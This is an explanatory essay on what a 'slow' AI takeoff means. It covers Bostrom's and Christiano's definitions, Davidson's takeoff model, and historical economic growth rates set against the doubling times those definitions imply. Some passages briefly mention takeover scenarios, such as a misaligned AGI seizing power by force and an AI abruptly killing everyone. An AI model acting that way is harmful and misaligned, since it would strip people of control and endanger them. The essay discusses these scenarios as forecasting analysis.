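# How fast is a "slow" AI takeoff? Economic growth, institutions and the two senses of "slow"

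## What does "slow" mean when people speak of a slow AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from mattering little to transforming the world. Some writers use the term more narrowly, for the period between AI that roughly matches a person and AI that far surpasses everyone. Researchers who worry about the risks of advanced AI have debated how fast a takeoff would be since the 2000s, because the speed affects how much warning people would get and whether one company or country could gain a lead that no one else could close. In this debate, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all of it.

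The debate has mostly used the words "fast" and "slow". Outsiders tend to think "slow" means that a takeoff would last many decades, leaving enough time to adjust. But many of the people who use the word mean that AI will improve without a sudden jump, and a takeoff of that kind could be over in a few years.

### Bostrom's scale

One source of the calendar sense is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked how long machines would take to go from about human level to radical superintelligence, by which he meant an intellect vastly greater than that of all present-day humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives his three classes of takeoff as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days).

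*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Matthew Barnett's 2020 catalogue of the competing usages, shows why the classes matter in practice. A takeoff lasting decades would give governments time to react and let engineers try out a series of slightly stronger systems without staking everything on any one of them, whereas in a takeoff lasting hours, nobody outside the project would have time to do much.

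Bostrom thought the slow case the least likely of the three. He reasoned from a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. Bostrom expected effort to rise after human level, first because success attracts money and people, and later because the AI does more of the work on itself. Past a point he named "crossover", the system's own actions would produce most of the improvement. He saw no strong reason for recalcitrance to rise at the same rate, and several reasons why it might fall. Progress would then accelerate, so he judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely, though he didn't rule out a slow one. The reading-group summary describes this argument as unconvincing, mainly because it assumes that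 crossover lies close to human level.

On this scale a takeoff that lasts five years is moderate.

### Christiano's test

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), gave "slow" a different meaning, based on growth in world output. World output is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Christiano predicted that world output would double over "a complete 4 year interval" before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, and so on. The takeoff is slow if this happens, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling.

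The word "complete" means that the four-year doubling has to end before the one-year doubling begins. On a looser reading every takeoff would count as slow, because in a growing economy any one-year doubling sits inside a four-year window over which output has also at least doubled. An early reader of the essay pointed this out.

Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff for his *Takeoff speeds report*, restates Christiano's test as a ratio between successive doubling times. If output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. The ratio measures how abruptly growth speeds up, not how many years the takeoff lasts, so a takeoff can pass Christiano's test and still be over within a decade, at growth rates far above anything on record.

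The test rests on Christiano's expectation that AI that is "merely very powerful" would come before AI that is "incredibly powerful". The first might push growth to 50% a year and the second to 100%, and he put the likely gap between them at "years rather than months or decades". The 2020 post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes this forecast and adds that a takeoff with a rather short gap still counts as continuous if AI improves without sudden jumps. Christiano expected the weaker AI first mainly because a worse version of a thing is usually easier to build, and a slightly worse version of AGI would have almost as large an effect. If so, the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that weaker ones had already upended. People who expect a fast takeoff, as he described them, imagine a world much like that of 2018 in which somebody is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage,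 a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others.

So Bostrom calls a gap of years "moderate" and Christiano calls it "slow", without any disagreement about the facts. Barnett's catalogue also lists the "slow" takeoff of the economist Robin Hanson, who earned the label by denying that one AI project would pull ahead of the rest of the world, even though he thought AI could make the economy double every few months. Barnett has a separate category, "no takeoff", for people who think growth will never get anywhere near such rates, and perhaps never exceed 30% a year.

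### Shape, length and starting date

The word "slow" covers three separate questions: whether AI advances continuously, how many years the takeoff lasts, and when it starts.

The first sense of "slow" concerns the path of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above the level expected from past progress, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly in line with earlier trends, with no project suddenly getting far ahead of all the others. Guns developed continuously, with modest improvements from the arquebus to the musket to the rifle. Nuclear weapons were a discontinuity because a chain reaction needs many parts in place before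 it happens at all.

The definition leaves room for judgment about which trend to extrapolate. Someone extrapolating from the 1700s would have missed the industrial revolution, but it falls roughly on a steeply accelerating curve fitted to ten thousand years of world output.

The definition does not specify a number of years. Barnett's example is GANs, a type of image generator, which produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and faces that could nearly pass for photographs by late 2018. Each paper in between made a small improvement on the one before, but the whole development took four years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar point with the slope of Everest, which is also gradual and continuous but which you would not want to ski down.

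A takeoff's starting date is a matter of timelines. A timeline is the time from today until AI reaches a given level, while a takeoff's length is the time from its start to its end. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* compares two takeoffs that differ only in whether they start soon or late. People would have equally long to respond during either takeoff, but much longer to prepare for the later one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* puts timelines and takeoff speeds in a two-by-two grid, and many at the company thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest combination.

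Forecasters disagree about whether a takeoff that starts early will also be slow. OpenAI argued that it will, because if AGI comes soon, there will be less idle computing power for a new method to exploit all at once. Davidson finds a similar link if the amount of training AGI requires is held fixed. A faster takeoff then means a later AGI, because the earlier systems did less to speed up the research. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, expects the reverse. She writes in a footnote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that people who believe in slower takeoffs will probably also expect a longer wait for AI that automates science. Her claim is compatible with Davidson's because he holds the difficulty of AGI fixed and she lets it vary. Anyone who thinks AI research is hard to accelerate will tend to expect both a late start and a slow takeoff.

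The same ambiguity led to a dispute over Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. In a line-by-line discussion of the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast takeoff, called the phrasing disingenuous. He argued that slow-takeoff views usually put the large impacts later, counting from the present. The impacts come "earlier" only relative to the arrival of superintelligence, and that date shifts with one's beliefs about how AI improves. Yudkowsky has a point about the wording, but his objection doesn't refute Christiano's claim about the order of events.

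The table leaves out the starting date and uses the other two questions for its rows and columns. The top right cell draws on *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan.

| | Short (up to a few years) | Long (decades) |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous** | Davidson's forecast: about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, with no leap in between | Kapoor and Narayanan: AI crosses no sharp threshold, AGI has no immediate effect, and any transformation of the economy is long-term and uncertain |
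| **Discontinuous** | Yudkowsky: the economy grows at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone | Davidson's hypothetical: AI's abilities leap, but regulation and other bottlenecks hold back their use and give way only over decades |

Somebody who says "slow takeoff" could mean either cell of the top row, or the whole right-hand column.

Whether a takeoff is short also depends on how time is measured. Barnett's catalogue includes a proposal by Tobias Baumann to measure a takeoff in economic time, which adjusts for the rate of growth, or in political time, which adjusts for the rate of social change. Seven years in which the world economy doubles three times is long in economic time but short in calendar time, which matters to a regulator who needs four years to write a rule.

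### What AI can do and what it changes

The bottom right cell of the table makes sense only because it combines two things, a leap in what AI can do and a slow spread of the consequences. Davidson gives them separate names. A capabilities takeoff concerns the systems themselves. His main measure of it is the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them, and that there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the work.

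An impact takeoff is the period in which AI's effects on the world grow from noticeable to the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, with economic growth perhaps ten times faster than before. For the economy, Davidson sets the starting point at about $5 trillion a year of added output.

Davidson thinks fast gains in AI ability make fast effects more likely, but either can advance faster than the other. Scarce equipment, safety worries and regulation could keep capable systems out of the economy for a long time. Or firms might adopt better systems more quickly than they adopted worse ones, so that the effects are concentrated towards the end. In the extreme case, rules keep AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned AGI, one whose aims conflict with those of its makers, takes power by force. Davidson thinks the impact takeoff is probably the more important of the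 two and the harder to forecast.

A smooth rise in ability can therefore look abrupt in economic statistics, which is the theme of *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. Total output rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, and in the fourth it multiplies by more than five. AI's growth rate never changes, but the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test because no four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects more broadly to using output as the measure.

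Forecasts of what AI will be able to do and of the effect it will have can be decades apart. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to put the machines to work, it was 2116. AI has moved so quickly since 2023 that neither date deserves much weight now, but the 69-year gap is still striking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report that language models drafted and researchers at the think tank RAND directed and checked, compares the two results. It concludes that much disagreement about AGI comes from people forecasting different things, some of them technical capability, others deployment or the transformation of society. Plenty of disagreement remains, it adds, even when everyone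 agrees on the definitions.

### The dispute over the word

Readers noticed that "slow" could mislead as soon as Christiano's essay appeared. In the online discussion in 2018, one reader objected that a slow takeoff called to mind science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades or centuries and institutions have had ample time to adapt. Christiano was talking about a few years, and had warned in the essay that the world might well mishandle them. Another reader had usually taken the phrase to imply that ordinary institutions would cope and so there was little to worry about. A third admitted to having mistaken Christiano's view for a much tamer one.

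Barnett preferred "continuous" because it draws attention to whether one project breaks away from the rest. Some people disliked that term too, since a curve can be mathematically continuous and still be nearly vertical.

The term was still in use in 2024, when Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objected to it in a post titled *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time, and argued that the label was misleading because such a takeoff might take less. In a smooth takeoff AI helps to build better AI throughout, while in a sharp one it contributes little to AI research until near the end, so the smooth kind could well finish sooner. Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements, would have accepted "soft" and "hard", and thought "continuous" and "discontinuous" had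 too many syllables to catch on. Raemon worried that policymakers just starting to pay attention to AI would hear "slow" and conclude that they had more time.

Raemon offered to bet that the confusion would have real consequences. One commenter was willing to take the other side, depending on the terms, and would certainly have bet against any president using the phrase "slow takeoff" in a speech. Other commenters thought "smooth" and "soft" were no better than the old words, because they still sound reassuring and an ordinary person living through such a takeoff might find it abrupt. One suggestion was to speak of long and short duration. Another was to drop the adjectives and say how many years lie between a named starting point and end point, which is clumsier but harder to misread. Its proponent cared most about the time from when senior government officials realize AGI is approaching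 until there are AI systems capable of taking over.

### Cotra's yardstick

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, similarly looked for something to count. She argued in February 2026 that "AGI" and "superintelligence" are hard to pin down as end points, so it helps to ask what AI does to the outside world. Her measure is progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, computer hardware, robots and spacecraft. The baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved these technologies over the past 20 years or so. She asks how many years of progress, at that pace, these fields will make in each calendar year if AI can do all the intellectual work of those scientists in 2028.

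On the fast view, AI that automates AI research improves itself to far beyond human level within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, then advances so quickly that inventions that would have taken people centuries take months, weeks or days. Cotra adds in a footnote that the AI's own cognitive abilities would improve smoothly, though rapidly, throughout. The change would therefore look sudden only to people outside the AI companies.

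On the slow view, the feedback also happens, but it requires machines to take over physical work too, throughout the chain of industry that produces AI. That takes longer, and signs of it would appear in the physical world before AI could fully replace the scientists. In Cotra's account, even this version leads to a science-fiction world "within a matter of years".

A country with a six-month lead in AI can probably dictate to the others if that lead is worth centuries of weapons research, but this is much less clear if it is worth a few years. Cotra would gladly slow AI down if that gave people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrived.

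She suspects that many people who are unworried about extinction now expect AGI, or something they call AGI, very soon, but think AI will take a very long time to remake the physical world. On her graph, that is no takeoff at all. In their view, AI that automates research will speed it up modestly or merely keep it from stagnating, and rich economies will keep growing at 2% a year, or perhaps 2.5%.

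## How fast is a slow takeoff, set beside the growth on record?

Christiano's test uses doubling times, and it is easy to miss how much growth they imply. If output doubles in n years at a steady pace, its growth rate each year is

2^(1/n) − 1

To double in eight years, an economy must grow 9.1% a year; to double in four years, 18.9%; in two years, 41%; and in one year, 100%.

The world economy currently grows by about 3% a year. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) projected 3.1% for 2026 and 3.2% for 2027 in its *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026), assuming that the year's war stayed limited. Its October forecast for 2026 was also 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). At these rates output doubles in 22 or 23 years. For output to double in four years, as in a "slow" takeoff, growth would have to be about six times as fast as it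 is today.

### From the four-year doubling to the one-year doubling

Suppose world output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one. This path passes the test comfortably. The table starts it at 100 and compares it with an economy that keeps doubling every 22 years.

| Years since the start | Growth rate in the latest stage | World output | World output at today's pace | Years needed at today's pace to reach the same output |
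|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 18.9% a year | 200 | 113 | 22 |
| 6 | 41% a year | 400 | 121 | 44 |
| 7 | 100% a year | 800 | 125 | 66 |

Output is eight times larger after seven years, and at today's pace the same growth would take 66 years. The United States took 71 years to grow that much, from 1953 to 2024, according to the inflation-adjusted annual figures in *Real Gross Domestic Product*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. In 1953 the country had not started building its interstate highways, and none of its airlines flew jets.

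Under this test, a "slow" takeoff can take just five years from the start of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling, because the second can begin as soon as the first ends. Output would quadruple in that time, compared with growth of 17% at today's pace. The test also places no limit on how fast output grows afterwards.

Christiano's second condition, an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling, makes the test slightly stricter. On the five-year path, the first two-year stretch in which output doubles starts after two years and eight months, because it includes the first eight months of the explosive final year. An eight-year doubling has to finish before that point, which it will if growth averaged about 4.4% a year over the five years and four months before the takeoff began. That would be a mild boom, at a rate the world economy has reached before.

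The eight-year condition rules out paths that would otherwise count as slow even though growth goes from ordinary to explosive from one year to the next. For example, output could grow by 3.2% a year for three years, grow by 82% in the fourth and double in the fifth. A complete four-year doubling would then come before the first one-year doubling.

All of this is slow only compared with the fast takeoff Christiano was arguing against, in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30% (quoted in Yudkowsky and Christiano). An economy growing at 3,000% a year doubles every ten or eleven weeks.

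### The fastest economies on record

The next table compares the thresholds with some of the fastest periods of growth that economists have measured. The figures for Britain are estimates, and all figures are rounded except the thresholds and those for the United States.

| Economy and period | Growth a year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1760 to 1830 | 1% to 2% | 35 to 70 years |
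| World, 2026 | 3.1% | 23 years |
| World, 1950 to 1973 | nearly 5% | 15 years |
| South Korea, early 1960s to mid-1990s | about 9% | 8 years |
| China, 1980 to 2010 | about 10% | 7 years |
| United States, 1940 to 1943 | 17.9% | 4.2 years |
| *Threshold: four-year doubling* | *18.9%* | *4 years* |
| Guyana, 2019 to 2024 | about 40% | 2 years |
| *Threshold: one-year doubling* | *100%* | *1 year* |

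Britain's Industrial Revolution is the closest precedent for the kind of change a takeoff would bring, because new technology transformed a whole society that had no richer country to copy. But the change was slow. In the discussion under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one commenter used the Maddison Project, a database of historical output and population, to calculate that Britain's population grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Output grew faster than population, but still only by 1% or 2% a year in the decades when steam power and cotton mills spread, which would count as sluggish in a rich country today. The Industrial Revolution was a break with the past because earlier growth had been much slower and because the faster growth continued for two centuries.

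World output grew fastest in the decades after the Second World War, at nearly 5% a year from 1950 to 1973. The world figure is the right one to compare because Christiano's test concerns the whole world. Several conditions favoured growth in those years. Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding and could adopt methods that American firms had already worked out, and population was growing unusually fast. Even so, the growth rate was only about a quarter of what is needed to double output in four years.

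South Korea and China grew much faster than the world average by catching up with richer countries. A poor country can import machines, designs and management methods that richer countries spent generations developing, and it can sell its products to their customers. South Korea grew by about 9% a year for more than three decades and China by about 10% for three decades, which is about the rate of Christiano's eight-year doubling. China is the more telling case because about a fifth of the world's people lived there, and its growth meant moving hundreds of millions of them from farms to cities and building the housing, ports and power stations they needed. It shows that a very large society can keep reorganising itself fast enough to grow by 10% a year for a generation, but not that the whole world could, since the world has no richer neighbour to learn from or sell to. Someone who expects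 AI to speed up growth could answer that AI would supply the new methods, so the whole world would be catching up with what AI had worked out.

Guyana is the only economy in the table whose growth over several years was faster than a doubling every four years. The country, which has fewer than a million people, began pumping oil from large offshore fields in December 2019. Its output grew by more than 40% in 2020 and by more than 60% in 2022, and by 2024 it was roughly five times the 2019 level. This is a poor precedent for the world as a whole, because foreign oil companies brought the capital and the engineers, and the tankers, refineries and buyers already existed elsewhere. Much of the income also went abroad, and the rest of Guyana's economy grew far more slowly than the oil sector.

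Guyana shows how an economy can grow so fast without every part of it changing at that speed. The oil came from ships far out at sea and needed little from the farms, shops and offices on land. A takeoff could begin in a similar way if data centres and automated factories formed a new sector that grew rapidly beside the old economy. But Guyana's new sector could sell to the rest of the world, whereas a new sector of the world economy would have to find its customers and raw materials within that economy.

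### The United States at war

A four-year doubling requires steady growth of 18.92% a year, and the United States came very close to that pace during the Second World War. According to FRED, output grew by 17.7% in 1941, 18.89% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943. The 1942 rate is the highest in the official annual series, which covers 1930 to 2025 in DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (GDP)* and averages 3.3%. The fastest year outside the war was 1936, at 12.9%.

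The pace did not last long enough to double the economy in four years. Growth was 8.8% in 1940 and 8.0% in 1944, so output rose by only 78% from 1939 to 1943 and by 77% from 1940 to 1944. The fastest doubling in the series took six years, from 1938 to 1944. Output fell by 13% over the next three years and did not pass its wartime peak until 1951.

The government drove this growth. In January 1942 President Roosevelt created the War Production Board to direct industry, and within weeks civilian car production stopped and the car plants switched to tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. The government rationed tyres, petrol and sugar. The armed forces grew from under half a million people in 1940 to about 12 million in 1945, while millions of women took paid work for the first time. At the peak, about two-fifths of the country's output went to the war.

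This precedent is good evidence that factories, supply chains and workforces can change direction quickly. In 1942 the United States was already the most advanced industrial economy in the world, so it was not catching up with anyone, yet it reorganised much of its industry in about two years.

But the country started from an unusually depressed position. Output had fallen by 26% between 1929 and 1933, and in 1939 it was only 10% above its 1929 level, after a decade in which it would normally have grown by about a third. War orders brought idle factories and millions of unemployed people back into use, which can happen only once. The government was also a single customer that knew what it wanted, and it bought enormous quantities, mostly of weapons that factories could build thousands of times to the same design. Civilians got little of this output, and its real value is difficult to measure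 because no ordinary market set the price of a bomber.

In a "slow" takeoff, the whole world economy would have to grow slightly faster than the United States did at its wartime peak for four years in a row, and then faster still. On the five-year path, growth in the final year is more than five times the American rate in 1942. Wartime America also had a government that could order factories to change what they made and a public that largely agreed on why, and a takeoff led by private companies might have neither.

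### Has growth sped up like this before?

So no large economy has kept up the growth that the test describes. But the test measures how abruptly growth speeds up, and a slow takeoff would be quite normal by that standard. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied a generalised version of the test to the past. It used estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of them originally by the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it checked how long output had taken to double and looked for an earlier doubling that had taken no more than four times as long.

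Before world output doubled in a given length of time, it had nearly always completed an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. The Industrial Revolution fits this pattern because slower doublings led up to it, each taking no more than four times as long as the next. The recovery after the Middle Ages also fits, though less neatly. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300. It had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300, but it had in the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Part of the growth after 1300 was recovery, because world output had shrunk between 1100 and 1300.

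AI Impacts found only two exceptions, both in prehistory:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, and it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC it doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. The records are so sparse that AI Impacts called this one only likely. It coincides with the beginning of farming, around 9000 BC.

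The only accelerations abrupt enough to count as "fast" happened when people took up farming, and those accelerations took thousands of years. Every acceleration since has been "slow" in Christiano's sense, and a four-year doubling followed by a one-year doubling would continue that pattern.

The pattern also allows more abrupt change than it seems to. World output doubled in about 15 years during the postwar boom, and a quarter of that is a little under four years. Growth could therefore jump from 3% a year straight to 19%, which doubles output in about four years, and the rule that AI Impacts tested would still hold. That jump would count as gradual by past standards, even though the people living through it would see growth rise about sixfold.

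### Three eras of growth, or one long acceleration

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson fitted the same long record with a model in which the world economy passes through a few growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. He used DeLong's estimates but substituted newer figures for the distant past, so that the series reached back two million years.

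Robin Hanson's preferred model of long-run growth has three modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years once farming dominated. Industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years. The annual growth rates are about 0.0003%, 0.08% and 12%, so farming and industry each grew more than a hundred times faster than the mode before.

Hanson combined an older mode x with a newer mode y using a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution:

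output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number a determines how sharp the transition is. When a is 1, the two modes add up. A very large a gives an almost instant switch to whichever mode is larger, and as a approaches zero the transition becomes ever more gradual. His best fit was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He attributed the difference to farming competing with hunting for the same land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming. This fits the results from AI Impacts, where the only failures of the "slow" pattern fall around the start of farming.

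On this account, a new growth mode is present long before it shows up in total output. It starts in a small sector that grows fast, and total growth picks up only when that sector becomes a large share of the economy. Hanson gives science as a suggestive example. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, and at that time world output took roughly a century to double.

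He then asked how fast a fourth mode might be if the next change resembled the earlier ones. His preferred model gave a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. A rougher model, which adds four exponential curves together, gave a range from about 18 days to four years. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected that within a century or so the economy would change, over less than five years, to doubling every month or faster, which is much faster than doubling in a year.

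Hanson's extrapolation deserves little confidence as a forecast. It relies on three jumps at most, and the earliest is the change from the evolution of animal brains to the spread of early humans, which he admitted was not obviously economic growth. His preferred model also had industry's full 6.3-year doubling time overtaking the old mode in about 2020. That has not happened, and world growth has been slower since 2000 than in the postwar boom, when the model already had growth speeding up.

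David Roodman tried a smoother model. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, used estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends at $74 trillion, in 1990 prices. In its simplest form, his equation makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

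growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is world output, and s and B are constants that Roodman estimated from the data. The growth rate is constant if B is zero, but if B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, because it has more people and resources to devote to new ideas and one person's idea can benefit everyone. Roodman's estimate of B was about 0.55, which means that each time output doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of about 1.46 and the next doubling takes about 68% as long as the last.

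Christiano's test allows a much sharper acceleration than this. After a four-year doubling, the next ones would take about 2.7, 1.9, 1.3 and 0.9 years. The five doublings together would take a little under eleven years, during which output would grow 32-fold. So even the smoothest reading of economic history gives a takeoff that ends about a decade after growth reaches 19% a year.

Under the equation, doubling times keep shrinking, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and output becomes infinite on a particular date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues used the same feature in population data to predict, playfully, an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved, and the predicted date has passed. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found growth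 rates compatible with a breaking point around 2052, give or take ten years.

Roodman added random shocks to the equation, partly hoping to make infinite output only a possibility. It remained almost certain, with a median date of 2047, plus or minus 16 years. He did not believe output would become infinite, because inventions take time to spread and natural resources can run down. In one of his simulations, resource depletion turned explosive growth into a collapse. He took the model's infinite output as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could turn sharply up or down, with AI the most plausible cause of an upturn.

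His model also fits parts of the historical record poorly. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, which suggests that the 19th century broke with the earlier trend. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. The curve that reaches infinity in 2047 has output growing by nearly 9% a year in 2026, about three times the actual rate.

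A standard explanation for the slowdown is that richer families began to have fewer children. Through most of history, more output fed more people, and more people produced more ideas, which raised output again. Falling birth rates broke this loop. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to explain why world growth accelerated for 10,000 years while output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for the past 150. If the explanation is right, Roodman's curve describes growth driven by a feedback loop that is now broken, and the case for another acceleration depends on whether AI could do the work that extra people used to do.

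### How good are the early figures?

All of these models use figures for periods with few or no records. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, but for most places and times scholars have had to guess the population and multiply it by a subsistence income to estimate output. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures economists have used widely, joked that they had not often "pulled numbers out of the sky."

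In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. The economist Michael Kremer had argued for this in a well-known 1993 paper. Garfinkel found very little support for it. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC ultimately came from a single speculative paragraph in a book that was already decades old. The better archaeological data were, if anything, in mild tension with the claim. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thought a one-off change explained that at least as well as a long acceleration did. He concluded that there was less reason to expect a future growth explosion than others had supposed.

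In a reply below the essay, Christiano accepted that the figures for the years from 1 to 1500 were very noisy. Standard estimates put growth in that period well above growth in the preceding 10,000 years, but an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 could change the comparison, and he thought the real errors might easily be larger. He did not accept that this favoured separate eras of constant growth. He argued that growth has plainly accelerated since 1500, the period with the most reliable data, and that a three-era model fits those data terribly. Such a model also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

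Roodman replied, in the same discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that Garfinkel had mostly rejected the version of the equation in which B equals 1. Growth still accelerates towards infinity with any B above zero, including Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. Roodman was open to the idea that acceleration came in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they were all in the past. But he pointed out that episodes are no reason to expect moderate growth, since Hanson's model consists of episodes and predicts the most extreme growth of all. Garfinkel leaned towards a messier picture, in which growth in each era followed no simple curve but stayed below a rough ceiling.

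The dispute has little bearing on how fast a slow takeoff would be. The disputed figures put premodern growth at fractions of 1% a year, and even a tenfold error would leave it far below 19%. But the dispute weakens the claim that a slow takeoff would follow an established pattern. The two exceptions that AI Impacts found fall within the period that Garfinkel trusted least, and DeLong's series for those millennia uses the same population estimates as Kremer's paper. According to a footnote from May 2020, the spreadsheet behind the count is also temporarily wrong. Without the early data, the only well-documented acceleration of world growth is the one that began with the Industrial Revolution, and it took about two centuries to raise growth from a fraction of 1% a year to its postwar peak of nearly 5%.

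## Would the economy really grow that fast?

No large economy has sustained growth of 19% a year, so the claim that a continuous takeoff would bring doublings within a few years rests on theory. The idea is that AI and robots could turn labour into something people build, like trucks and office blocks. Several of the economists who doubt the forecasts accept this in principle, but doubt that the conditions for it will hold soon, or in enough of the economy at once.

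### Workers that an economy can build

An economy produces things with capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour. It can add capital by investing part of its output, but it can't add people that way. If the number of workers stays the same, each new machine adds less output than the last. In a standard model in which labour earns 70% of all income, 10% more capital with the same workforce raises output by about 3%. With 10% more workers as well, output rises by 10%.

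If AI can do the thinking and robots the physical work, an economy can add workers by investing in machines. Those machines produce more output, and part of the increase can be invested in more machines. Growth then depends on how much the economy invests and how cheaply it can build a machine worker.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap that worker would have to be. In their simplest model, with no technological progress at all, output grows by more than 30% a year if

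cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They put the cost at about $15,000, by combining a rough estimate of how much computing the human brain does with the price of AI chips. At that cost the economy needs to invest 20% of its output, which Western countries have often done and East Asian ones have far exceeded. Growth of 30% a year doubles output in a little over two and a half years. The $15,000 is the shakiest number here. It covers computing power and electricity but no robot body, and nobody knows whether software could match the brain's efficiency.

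*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates the same loop with factories. In its example, automated factories could double their number in two years if they all built new factories, but only three quarters do so while the rest make other goods. The number of factories then grows by 75% every two years and doubles about every two and a half. Two years is a reasonable guess, since a power station or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build if permits cause no delay, and Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took ten months.

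Their other example leaves out building time. A robot that works around the clock puts in about five times the hours of a person on a 40-hour week, so if it replaces a $50,000 worker, it earns its owner $250,000 a year. The best humanoid robots cost about $100,000, and running one might cost $25,000 a year. The robot would pay for itself in under six months, and owners who reinvested everything could double their robots that often. The return would shrink, though, as robots multiplied and the price of the work they do fell.

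In the factory example, output grows by a constant 32% a year, which is faster than a four-year doubling but slower than a one-year doubling. If automated factories start at 1% of world output and everything else keeps growing by 3% a year, total growth is about 6% after ten years and reaches 19%, the rate of a four-year doubling, only after about 19 years. To get there sooner, the new sector would have to start larger or grow faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect its growth to speed up, because a bigger industrial base would also produce more AI, which would make the factories more efficient.

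They specify that they mean physical industry, not measured output. When something becomes very cheap, people may spend a smaller share of their income on it. Farming, for example, became much more productive and now accounts for less than 1% of American output.

### AI that does the research

The economy can also produce more from the same inputs if people find better methods. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so research effort has to keep growing to hold progress steady. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the United States in which research effort that grows by 10% a year raises productivity by about 3.2% a year. The number of human researchers limits progress, but more investment would produce more AI researchers, as it does with other machines.

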